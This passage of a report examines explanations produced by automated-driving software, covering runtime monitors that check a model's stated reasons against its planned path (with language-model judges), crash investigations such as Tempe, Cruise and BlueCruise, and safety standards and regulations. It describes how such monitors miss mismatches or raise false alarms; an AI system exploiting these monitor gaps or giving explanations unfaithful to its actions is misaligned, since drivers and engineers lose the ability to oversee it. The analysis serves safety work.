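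The alarm in *Lost in Fog* compares each explanation with one from a clean image of the same moment. A car in fog has no such image, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not claim that their alarm could run on the road. They propose several substitutes for the clean image.

The simplest check is to compare each explanation with the one before it. A sudden change would be suspicious if the scene had stayed the same, but the monitor would need another way to detect whether it had. Nguyen and colleagues also observed Alpamayo switching between conflicting decisions, such as turning left and turning right, from one step to the next. These switches would set off many alarms in clear weather, although some might be justified. In slowly thickening fog, the check could miss errors, because each explanation could match the previous one while both are wrong.

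A car could instead add a little noise to its own images and check whether the explanation changes. This would show how fragile the current explanation is, but the model would have to run at least twice, and each run took 8 to 15 seconds in the researchers' set-up. A small separate model could also learn from paired clean and degraded scenes to predict large deviations using only the explanation. It would be fast, but it could have the same weakness in dense fog, where the text stays fluent.

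*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot models, describes scores that need no reference. They measure the model's uncertainty about each action token, for instance by how widely its probabilities were spread over the alternatives. Alpamayo does not produce its final path as tokens, so a monitor could apply such scores only to its words. Those probabilities could show uncertainty even when the wording is confident, but *Lost in Fog* did not test them.

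### Checking the reason against the path

A car's explanation can always be compared with its planned path. Yu and colleagues built monitors that check whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, using the 100 sound explanations from their Alpamayo 1.5 tests. By human judgement, 26 of the paths did not match the explanation, and nine were unsafe.

Their simplest monitor translates text and path into fixed labels and compares them. The others give both to a language model or similar judge, with or without measurements of the path's position relative to the lane on a detailed map:

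| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matches wrongly flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no lane data | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | Not timed |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lane data | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | Not timed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lane data | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
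| Jev 1.14, lane data | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Lane data mainly prevented false alarms on bends. On one bend, a path that correctly moved slightly left around a rubbish bin still ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

The speed of checking is still a problem. Alpamayo produces a new plan about every tenth of a second, and the only judge fast enough to keep up, Jev 1.14, wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching paths. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could check about one plan in 38, or one every 3.75 seconds. That may be enough, since consecutive plans overlap, but a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres between checks.

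Despite these false alarms, mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matched ones (seven of 26, compared with two of 74), though the numbers are small. Two simple monitors that ignored the text flagged at most four of the nine unsafe paths, but stronger monitors might do better. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the judges with lane data flagged seven to ten.

These results depend on people first removing the unsound explanations. On the road, a car that reported a nonexistent gap in traffic and then steered into it would pass the check. A complete monitor would also have to compare the explanation with the images, as Foutter and colleagues' critic does during training.

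The same difficulty limits the robot-arm method, in which the arm carries out whichever movement best matches its written plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this method improved success by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. The arm's written plans were always correct on familiar tasks, so they were a good standard for choosing a movement. Alpamayo's explanations are often not sound enough for that, and a car would also have to predict what other road users will do.

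How sensitive an alarm should be depends on what the car does when it goes off. At Yu and colleagues' strictest setting, 77% to 88% of the lane-aware monitors' alarms were correct, but they caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches. That setting might suit an emergency stop, because stopping needlessly is risky. At the loosest setting, the judges caught at least 88% of mismatches, but more than half of their alarms were false, which is acceptable only if the alarm just saves the plan for engineers to review. Waiting for two alarms in a row had an effect similar to using a stricter setting. With a small judge, it raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Yu and colleagues scored recorded plans and did not let the alarms control a car, so they could not measure how many collisions the emergency stops would prevent or cause.

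## Cars in use and crash investigations

Automated cars on the road in 2026 mostly show people what the software has detected and whether it is driving, with little explanation of why it acts. Crash investigators have published detailed records of what some cars' software registered in the seconds before a collision. These records can be used to work out what information an explanation could have given the people responsible for the car, and whether they would have had time to use it.

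### What occupants see

Tesla's driver assistance, which the driver must supervise, shows an animated view of the road on the touchscreen. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model Y owner's manual, the view includes vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and kerbs, and highlights the objects that the system is "actively controlling for". A highlight is a feature-based explanation, so if a cyclist is highlighted, the driver can't tell from the highlight whether the car is about to slow down, wait or steer around the cyclist.

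Tesla cautions that the picture may not show everything the system takes into account. A driver who sees a pedestrian on the road but not on the screen can't tell whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian or the display just left them out. Tesla also doesn't describe how the software selects the highlights, so drivers can't judge whether they are faithful. An older Cybertruck version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* adds that the screen displays the car's intended action, such as creeping forward to get a better view at a junction. That message counts as a reason because it includes the purpose of the action.

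The Model Y manual also tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue at a junction, because its behaviour may seem inconsistent. This is sensible advice for drivers who would pay less attention after making a prediction, but it also discourages supervising drivers from learning to anticipate the car's behaviour, which is the learning that makes explanations most useful to them.

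Other messages give instructions without reasons. Tesla North's *Tesla Updates FSD with New “Hands Ready” Visual Prompt* (2026) describes one that reads "Keep your hands ready to steer". The prompt may make a driver more alert, but it doesn't indicate what to look for.

Tesla also appears to use some form of reasoning model in cars it has sold. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes from May 2026, lists a plan to extend reasoning "to all behaviors beyond destination handling". This implies that the software already reasoned about destinations, but the notes don't mention showing that reasoning to drivers. After taking over, drivers can select their reason for doing so on the screen. The update also shows how far the car has driven without an intervention and the driver's longest streak. The selected reasons could help engineers find faults, but seeing the streak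 might make some drivers slower to intervene when they are unsure.

Level 3 cars must make clear who is driving. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) identifies three companies selling such systems: Honda in Japan, BMW in Germany, and Mercedes-Benz in Germany and parts of the United States. The US version of the Mercedes-Benz system worked only in conditions such as heavy motorway traffic, at up to 64 km/h. Mercedes-Benz and BMW use turquoise lights on the steering wheel to show the system's status, but these don't explain the car's manoeuvres. Hua and colleagues recommend that displays also give anticipatory information, which could prepare the driver before a takeover request.

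### How drivers misread displays

Drivers often miss or misunderstand even simple status messages. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of Level 2 systems, about half of them on real roads. In a simulator experiment by Cahour and colleagues with Renault employees, 38% of drivers in the group that kept their hands on the wheel did not know the system could switch itself off. They ignored the signal that it had done so or mistook it for something else.

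In an American on-road study by Novakazi and colleagues, only 10% of participants correctly understood both the car's automation modes and their own responsibilities in each. A driver confused about either could misuse a good explanation, for example by taking "Slowing for cyclist" as confirmation that the car is in charge.

Drivers also know little about what the systems can't do. In a 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 9% of more than 700 people knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Drivers can't learn of this limit from a screen that shows pedestrians clearly by day. About 20% of respondents wrongly believed that drivers could take their hands off the wheel, although Autopilot displays a prompt to keep them on it.

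Two of the studies found that drivers rated their understanding highly but did badly when tested, especially on the system's limits. A Chinese study found closer agreement between drivers' ratings and their test results. The Department for Transport recommends clearer displays, better driver monitoring, training, and alerts that combine sight, sound and touch. Most of this evidence is about the system's status and capability rather than its reasons for particular decisions, and only one of the 59 studies took place in the UK. Still, it suggests that many drivers would benefit more from learning what the car cannot detect than from hearing why it has just braked.

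### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the software classified the woman as the car approached:

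| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
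| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

The safety driver looked down towards her phone 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. The tablet beside her showed only the route and the car's movement. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

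The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It did not test whether an explanation would have helped, so any answer is a counterfactual judgement. Text on the tablet would almost certainly have made no difference, because the driver wasn't looking at it. She might have heard a spoken explanation, but for most of the approach a faithful one would have been reassuring. The software did not place the pedestrian in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact. It planned to slow down 3.6 seconds before the impact, but only because the route turned right at the next junction. Announcing "Slowing for right turn" would have been accurate but would not have warned the driver about the pedestrian.

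An alarm triggered by the changing classifications could have done more. Suppose it had sounded at the second change, 4.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 80 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. With the times assumed earlier, the driver would have needed 2.5 seconds to look up, decide and reach the brake, followed by a hard stop:

$$20 \times 2.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 50 + 25 = 75 \text{ metres}$$

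The car would have stopped about 5 metres short of the woman. If the alarm had sounded only at the first "bicycle" label, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have reached her at about the moment the driver touched the brake. A driver with a foot already over the pedal, as Uber's procedures required, would have reacted somewhat faster.

An alarm that sounds whenever the software reclassifies an object is easy to design in hindsight, but the NTSB doesn't report how often classifications changed during uneventful driving. A driver who heard the alarm at every junction would soon ignore it. Uber was already concerned about false alarms, so after detecting an emergency, its software waited one second without braking or alerting the driver.

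The alarm also wouldn't have needed to give a reason, since a tone would have made the driver look up just as quickly. Automatic braking would have been better than an alarm. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a system that could brake for pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

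Explanations might have been more useful before the night of the crash. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. If the tablet had shown the software's classifications, she might have learned that it did not recognise people crossing between junctions, much as Motional's safety driver learned about its planner's blind spot for cyclists. But she would have had to watch both the road and the tablet, and that night she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. Engineers reviewing the classifications would have been more likely to find the fault.

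### The Cruise crash and remote assistance

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. The robotaxi, which had nobody aboard, hit her, stopped, and then moved again with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

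| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging the woman |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel causes the software to begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The message "Side impact, pulling over" would have explained the car's decision faithfully but badly misdescribed the collision. The remote assistants in Arizona had no chance to correct the mistake, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over by the time they connected.

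An explanation could have helped only if the car had waited. Suppose it had stayed where it was and asked the assistants for permission to pull over, giving a side impact as the reason and including the video. One assistant later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV", which is hard to reconcile with a side impact, so an assistant who compared the video with the stated reason would probably have refused. This is again a counterfactual judgement, and most of the benefit would have come from waiting, since the explanation would only have made the software's mistake easier to spot.

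Koopman also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if the car blocks traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to move quickly because of earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone reading an explanation. When the US road-safety regulator closed its investigation, it recorded the recall and Cruise's statement that an updated car would have remained stationary in this crash (NHTSA, 2025).

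Remote assistants and the people they report to rely on what the car sends. Within seconds of the crash, the car sent a three-second video of the collision, and about three minutes later it sent a 14-second video. Neither showed the dragging. The assistants had seen and heard more through the live connection, but Cruise's incident team rated the crash as minor based on their description. A message that clearly told the wider response team about the dragging came more than six hours after the crash. The team needed to know what the car did after it first stopped, and an explanation of why it stopped would not have included that.

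The crash is poor evidence about remote assistance in slower situations. When a car has stopped for an empty bag, as in SAE International's example, the remote assistant has time to compare the software's label with the camera image. An explanation is much more likely to help in that case than during a seven-second manoeuvre.

### Two crashes with hands-free driver assistance

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on American motorways, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Its display shows whether the driver may let go of the wheel, and it sounds an alert when the driver looks away for too long. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the impacts.

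In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about a second at most. The car had alerted him twice in the previous half-minute to watch the road. He might well have seen a warning on the screen, since he kept looking at it, but the car's emergency braking system had not identified a hazard. The unit that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing from the crash, so no one can know what a faithful explanation would have contained.

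Ford designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 105 km/h, because the system might mistake signs or bridges for vehicles and brake suddenly. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. The car was travelling at 120 km/h. Whatever the sensors detected, Ford could have displayed "Will not slow for stopped vehicles" whenever the car passed 105 km/h, long before this driver was in danger. The message could plausibly have kept his eyes on the road, but this is far from certain, because the two alerts had only a brief effect.

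The record from the second crash, in Philadelphia, is more complete:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle detected ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | One moving vehicle, 71 metres ahead and off to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | One stationary vehicle, 15 metres ahead |

One second before the impact, the car's forward camera captured a stopped car about 30 metres ahead in its lane. A faithful explanation would then have been "No vehicle ahead". An attentive driver could have recognised this as wrong, but would already have seen the stopped car. At 114 km/h, the moving car would have travelled about 80 metres before a driver who had to look up could reach the brake.

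The driver was inattentive, impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. She held the phone in front of her, so the monitoring system recorded that she was watching the road. She was also driving about 43 km/h over the speed limit. An explanation based on what the car had detected would probably not have prevented this crash.

The NTSB asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, to distinguish drivers watching the road from drivers looking at a phone held up in front of it, to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding. These measures would either work even when the software has missed a hazard or make it less likely to miss one. The NTSB did not recommend that cars explain their decisions.

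### Field data on crash rates

None of these investigations and reviews links real-time explanations to crash rates. Hua and colleagues write that little is known about the real-world safety performance of Level 3 cars. Crash reporting is also patchy. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB wants regulators to require cars with Level 2 systems to record the alerts they give drivers. Researchers studying explanations would also need a record of the exact content and timing of each explanation.

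Comparing crashes before and after a company adds explanations would not isolate their effect, because the driving software usually changes too. Tesla's May 2026 update, for example, changed what drivers see on the screen but also brought new training, better image processing and a 20% faster reaction time. A convincing study would randomly turn explanations on in some cars and off in others, with the same driving software in both groups. It would count crashes in all driving, not only while the automation is on, because explanations might change how often people use the automation.

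A study of whether explanations prevent crashes would have to be very large. Suppose cars crash once per million kilometres and explanations prevent 10% of crashes. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1.5 billion kilometres of driving in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 100,000 cars per group, each driving 15,000 kilometres in a year. If explanations prevented 20% of crashes, about 24,000 cars per group would be enough. A manufacturer that updates its cars over the internet could run a trial of this size, but a university could not run one alone.

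Near misses would provide more data than collisions. In the NHTSA investigation, Cruise identified 1,113 reports that involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five of these were collisions. Takeovers are also common, but reviewers would have to judge from the recordings whether each one was necessary, without knowing whether the driver had received an explanation.

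## What engineering safety standards require of an explanation

A manufacturer can't wait for a trial of 1.5 billion kilometres before deciding whether to show explanations on the dashboard, so its engineers have to argue in advance that the design is safe enough. Voluntary standards, which are separate from binding vehicle law, set out how to build that argument.

### What each standard governs

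ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a fault that freezes the display. ISO 21448 instead covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but falls short, as when a fully working camera system fails to recognise a lorry in low sun. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for the triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose these shortfalls.

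ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to the AI parts of a vehicle. It helps developers write a safety argument for their own project and leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. Its Annex D treats explainability as a safety-related property, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026). But ISO labels that annex "informative", so it gives guidance, not requirements. The engineering-software company Ansys describes explainability as one of several properties that developers consider when they derive requirements, and that they may find inapplicable.

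*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, report no sign in more than 99% of frames that contain none, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These requirements all concern what the software detects, so a developer could meet them without producing any explanation.

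Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS, a 2021 guide from the University of York. Developers who follow it take a machine-learning component through six stages, from defining its task to monitoring it in use, and collect evidence for a safety argument as they go.

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that nobody will intervene during normal driving. A safety case for such a vehicle therefore can't rely on someone reading an explanation and braking.

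### Evidence for engineers, or a function in the car

Under these standards, engineers can use an explanation as evidence to find faults or support a safety argument. An explanation that a driver sees or hears on the road can also be a function of the car, like the speedometer. Because that function can fail, it needs its own hazard analysis.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator, followed ISO 26262 to examine a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. None of the six possible data storage malfunctions it listed could cause a hazard, but six of the eight possible malfunctions in alerts to the driver could. Becker and colleagues included the alerts only for completeness, because they counted alerts among the system's safety measures, but the contrast also applies to explanations.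 A false explanation in a log may waste an engineer's time, whereas the same explanation on a dashboard can stop a driver from looking for a hazard.

### A hazard analysis of "Road clear, keeping lane"

Suppose a Level 2 car displays "Road clear, keeping lane" whenever its software detects nothing in its path. The car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway towards a lorry stopped in its lane.

Becker and colleagues began by applying seven guidewords to each function to find ways it could go wrong. Applied to this message, the guidewords give:

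| Guideword | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | The message never appears | Little, unless the driver depends on it |
| More than intended | It vouches for more road than the sensors cover | Relaxes too much |
| Less than intended | It disappears on some clear stretches | Worries or takes over needlessly |
| Intermittent | It flickers | Looks at the screen instead of the road |
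| Incorrect direction | It appears when the road is blocked | Stops looking for hazards |
| Not requested | It appears while the driver is steering | Thinks the car is in control |
| Locked function | It stays on after a hazard appears | Stops looking for hazards |

The message in the lorry scenario can be false for several reasons, which different standards cover. If the display has frozen, the cause is a malfunction under ISO 26262. If the software has failed to recognise the lorry, the message accurately reflects what the software detected, and the shortfall in recognition falls under ISO 21448. The software might also have detected the lorry while its language model produced a stock phrase, which is the kind of AI error ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. The driver sees the same words in all three cases. An analysis that covered only electronic faults would miss the last two causes, which are probably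 more common in a car that runs on neural networks.

The next step is to rate the risk. ISO 26262 uses three scales: severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 means difficult or impossible to control). Together they give a rating from A to D, with D demanding the strictest development process, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. Hitting a stopped lorry at 110 km/h is S3. Exposure is harder to judge. Fast motorway driving takes up more than a tenth of driving time, which makes it E4, but a blocked lane is much rarer. For S3, the standard gives these ratings:

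| Exposure | Simply controllable (C1) | Normally controllable (C2) | Difficult or impossible to control (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (E2) | QM | A | B |
| Medium (E3) | A | B | C |
| High (E4) | B | C | D |

The false message makes the situation harder to control, which moves the rating to the right, but it doesn't make the crash more severe or the lorry more likely to be there. If an attentive driver would have braked easily but one reassured by the message would not brake in time, the rating rises by two or more steps in every row.

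Becker and colleagues found a jump of this size for a car that steers too little and leaves its lane. They rated the hazard B for a Level 2 car with an engaged driver and D with a disengaged driver. One study they cite found that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, while others suggest that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and 306 metres in 10 seconds.

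The message can therefore undermine ratings that engineers have given to other parts of the car. If they rated a braking failure as B because an attentive driver would step in, they would have to reconsider the rating after adding a display that makes drivers less attentive. With the catch rates assumed in the earlier break-even calculation, falsely reassured drivers would miss 70% of dangerous plans instead of 40%.

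In a robotaxi, by contrast, a false message to a passenger can't worsen the controllability rating. Becker and colleagues already give Level 4 and 5 cars the worst rating because they may have no steering wheel or pedals.

Engineers derive a safety goal from the rating. Here the goal might be that the car must never tell the driver the road is clear when something blocks its path within the distance the driver needs to stop. On the earlier assumptions, a driver who reads the message first needs 196 metres to stop at 110 km/h. A detector that only had to work within 80 metres, like the one in Hawkins' example, could not support the message at that speed.

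A detector may be accurate enough for driving but not for a display. Hawkins' detector is allowed to miss a stop sign in 5% of frames because the driving software combines many frames before it acts. At ten frames a second, that is one miss every two seconds on average, so a display that showed the result from each frame would flicker even though the detector met its requirement.

The easiest remedy is to delete "Road clear". "Keeping lane" describes what the car is doing without indicating whether the road ahead is clear, though a driver might still find it reassuring. A check against a separate sensor, such as radar, would catch some false messages, and a time limit would remove a frozen one. The warning light or tone for a detected hazard should not depend on this message.

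### Scoring explanations as evidence

Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA, studied explanations as evidence for engineers. The 19 criteria they derived from AMLAS and the three ISO publications cover seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation. They then assessed whether the output of each of six explanation methods could in principle satisfy each criterion.

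| Method | Output | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram with arrows from causes to effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path from a cause to its effect | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Change to the input that would change the decision | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | Text | 3 | 9 | 7 |
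| GradCAM | Heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A method earns two points for satisfying a criterion and one for partly satisfying it. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is eight points. The criteria ask for a directed chain from cause to hazard, the size of each effect, protection against misleading links created by some third factor, and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model scored eight. The best method outside the two causal ones, the counterfactual, scored three. The gap is

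$$\Delta = \frac{8-3}{2 \times 4} = 62.5\%$$

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also qualify, with gaps of 50% each. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages. In runtime monitoring, reasoning traces and the structural causal model both score four points out of six, so text like Alpamayo's is as admissible there as a causal diagram. That score covers the text's use as an alarm signal, not whether a driver should see it.

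#### Why a ranked list is not a chain

Priyadershi and colleagues describe SHAP as the most common method in research on explaining automated driving. It divides a prediction among the inputs and ranks them by their share. Suppose the top two entries for a crash are "washed-out image" and "missed lorry". The washed-out image may have caused the software to miss the lorry, or a failing camera may have washed out the image and separately lost the part of the picture with the lorry in it. The ranking would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More accurate shares wouldn't help, because the list doesn't show whether one entry caused the other.

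Priyadershi and colleagues base this on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing a condition from creating it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$$

If *Y* is the error in the planned path and *X* is darkness, the expression on the left is the average error in scenes that happen to be dark, and the one on the right is the average error when someone darkens the scene and changes nothing else. The two can differ because dark scenes also have different traffic, different speeds and more tired drivers. Priyadershi and colleagues classify SHAP, heat maps and reasoning traces as observational.

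#### The right type of output can still be wrong

A causal diagram whose arrows are all wrong would still get full marks for containing a directed chain. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their test demonstrates it. They fitted a causal model to data from one NVIDIA driving model, using 1,996 recorded clips with seven kinds of image disturbance. At the strictest setting, the causal model linked only brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the planned path. It linked fog at a looser setting, but never motion blur, rain or blocked sensors, although all of them affected the path. When used to identify the root cause from its later effects, the causal model was right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time.

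In one reported failure, brightened images led to a bad path. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the causal model identified a symptom as the cause, and the reasoning trace did not change. The example was chosen from cases where the trace had not changed, so it isn't evidence against traces in particular. Among the quarter of disturbed cases with the largest path deviations, the trace changed 48.4% of the time, which is a fairer measure. The 0.99 correlation quoted from *Lost in Fog* is much more impressive, but it compares averages.

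The scores are the researchers' own judgements. They ran only three of the six methods, on a single driving model and dataset. They correctly report that no single one-step change to a score would alter their conclusions. But two unfavourable changes would reduce the gap to 25% for incident investigation and 17% for data management, both below the threshold. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters dispute.

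### How strictly to read "causal"

Priyadershi and colleagues interpret references to causes and effects in a standard as requiring causes in Pearl's sense. They state this choice openly, and their conclusions depend on it most. They concede that other readings would favour no particular method.

Safety engineers usually interpret the demand for a causal chain more loosely. Becker and colleagues identified 1,005 possible causes of unsafe behaviour in the lane-keeping system, such as a loose connection to a sensor, and traced each one through an unsafe command to a hazard. They built these directed chains from diagrams and engineering judgement, without any explanation method. On this reading, the safety analysis must contain a chain, but a ranked list can help an engineer construct it. Priyadershi and colleagues accept ranked lists for this kind of screening, as long as nobody presents them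 as the main causal evidence. Their hazard identification stage takes several criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety analysis of AI systems but, according to ISO, not hazard analysis. The demand for a chain may therefore be valid but belong to a later step.

Even a causal model in Pearl's sense may not be the best source of evidence. Each of the 1,996 clips appears in the data once with clean images and 39 times with disturbed ones. Because the researchers created the disturbances themselves, comparing the clean and disturbed versions of a clip is an experiment, and the difference is a causal effect. This simple comparison detected all seven disturbances, more than the fitted causal model did, but Priyadershi and colleagues class it as association. It measures the effect of the fog but doesn't reveal the steps between the fog and the bad path, which a causal chain needs. The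 tests that edited a model's stated reasons were also interventions and produced better evidence about what steers the car than any ranking or diagram in this study.

### Certification and the next editions

*The contribution of XAI for the safe development and certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. It concludes that explanation methods can help developers by exposing biases and failures, but will probably have a limited effect on certification, which relies on complete and correct information about a system. An explanation that reveals one fault is useful to a developer even if it misses ten others, but a certifier needs to know about those too.

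ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on October 7 it registered two parts of a full international standard to follow it, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts. Part 2 sets out general requirements meant to apply to any AI technology, with later parts adding detail for methods such as machine learning. Neither part's published scope mentions explanations. In June, ISO also began a report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to particular automotive uses, which could naturally include a worked example of a driver display.

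ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, and a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* reached balloting in October 2026. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027, with the software requirements adapted to machine learning. Becker and colleagues analyzed the standard before the current edition came out in December 2018 and found no clear guidance on rating controllability for automated vehicles. Clear guidance in the third edition would help manufacturers judge how much a reassuring message adds to the risk.

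## What vehicle regulations require cars to tell people

Vehicle regulations require cars to tell people whether the automation is on, when they must take over and, in some cases, which manoeuvre is coming. None of the rules described here requires a car to tell the driver why it made a particular decision. Manufacturers that display reasons do so by choice, and must comply with rules written mainly for warning lights and takeover requests.

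### Takeover requests at Level 3

Much of this law comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle regulations. In most countries that apply these regulations, an authority must approve each model before it goes on sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The original version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

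The car must show the driver whether the system is active and signal failures, emergency manoeuvres, lane changes and takeover requests. A light or symbol is enough for a lane change, but a takeover request (called a "transition demand" in the regulation) also needs a sound or vibration.

If the driver doesn't respond within 4 seconds, the car must make the request more insistent and include a vibration. It must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself, except after a severe failure. When the car knows in advance that it will need the driver, for instance at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. Suppose it holds 130 km/h for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for:

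$$36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} = 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

A driver who hears "Motorway exit ahead" half a kilometre before the exit has time to take over calmly. For an unforeseen event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, and there may be no time to explain why.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer makes that choice. The request must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and explanatory text is optional. Requiring the picture but not the text fits the simulator evidence, in which drivers took over, on average, in less time than it takes to say a sentence.

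Under UNECE rules, the car may start an ordinary lane change only if there is a reason for it, such as overtaking a slower vehicle. The manufacturer must demonstrate to the approval authority's inspectors that the car follows this rule, but the car only has to show the driver that it is changing lanes, not why.

### Driver assistance and the watching driver

An explanation matters more at Level 2, where the driver has to catch the software's mistakes. The original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, requires the car to inform the driver about the system's status, its failures, the limits it is reaching and the manoeuvres it intends to make. The car's messages must also encourage the driver to understand the system's "intended control outputs". This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring an explanation, but an output is an action, such as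 steering left, so a car can comply by announcing the action without giving the reason.

The car must continuously show the speed limit that its software has determined, which is an input to its driving decisions. If the software misreads a 35 mph sign as 85, as in the McAfee experiment, a compliant display would show 85. That would be a faithful feature-based explanation of why the car is speeding up. The regulation doesn't require the car to show other inputs, such as whether the software has detected a red light or a cyclist.

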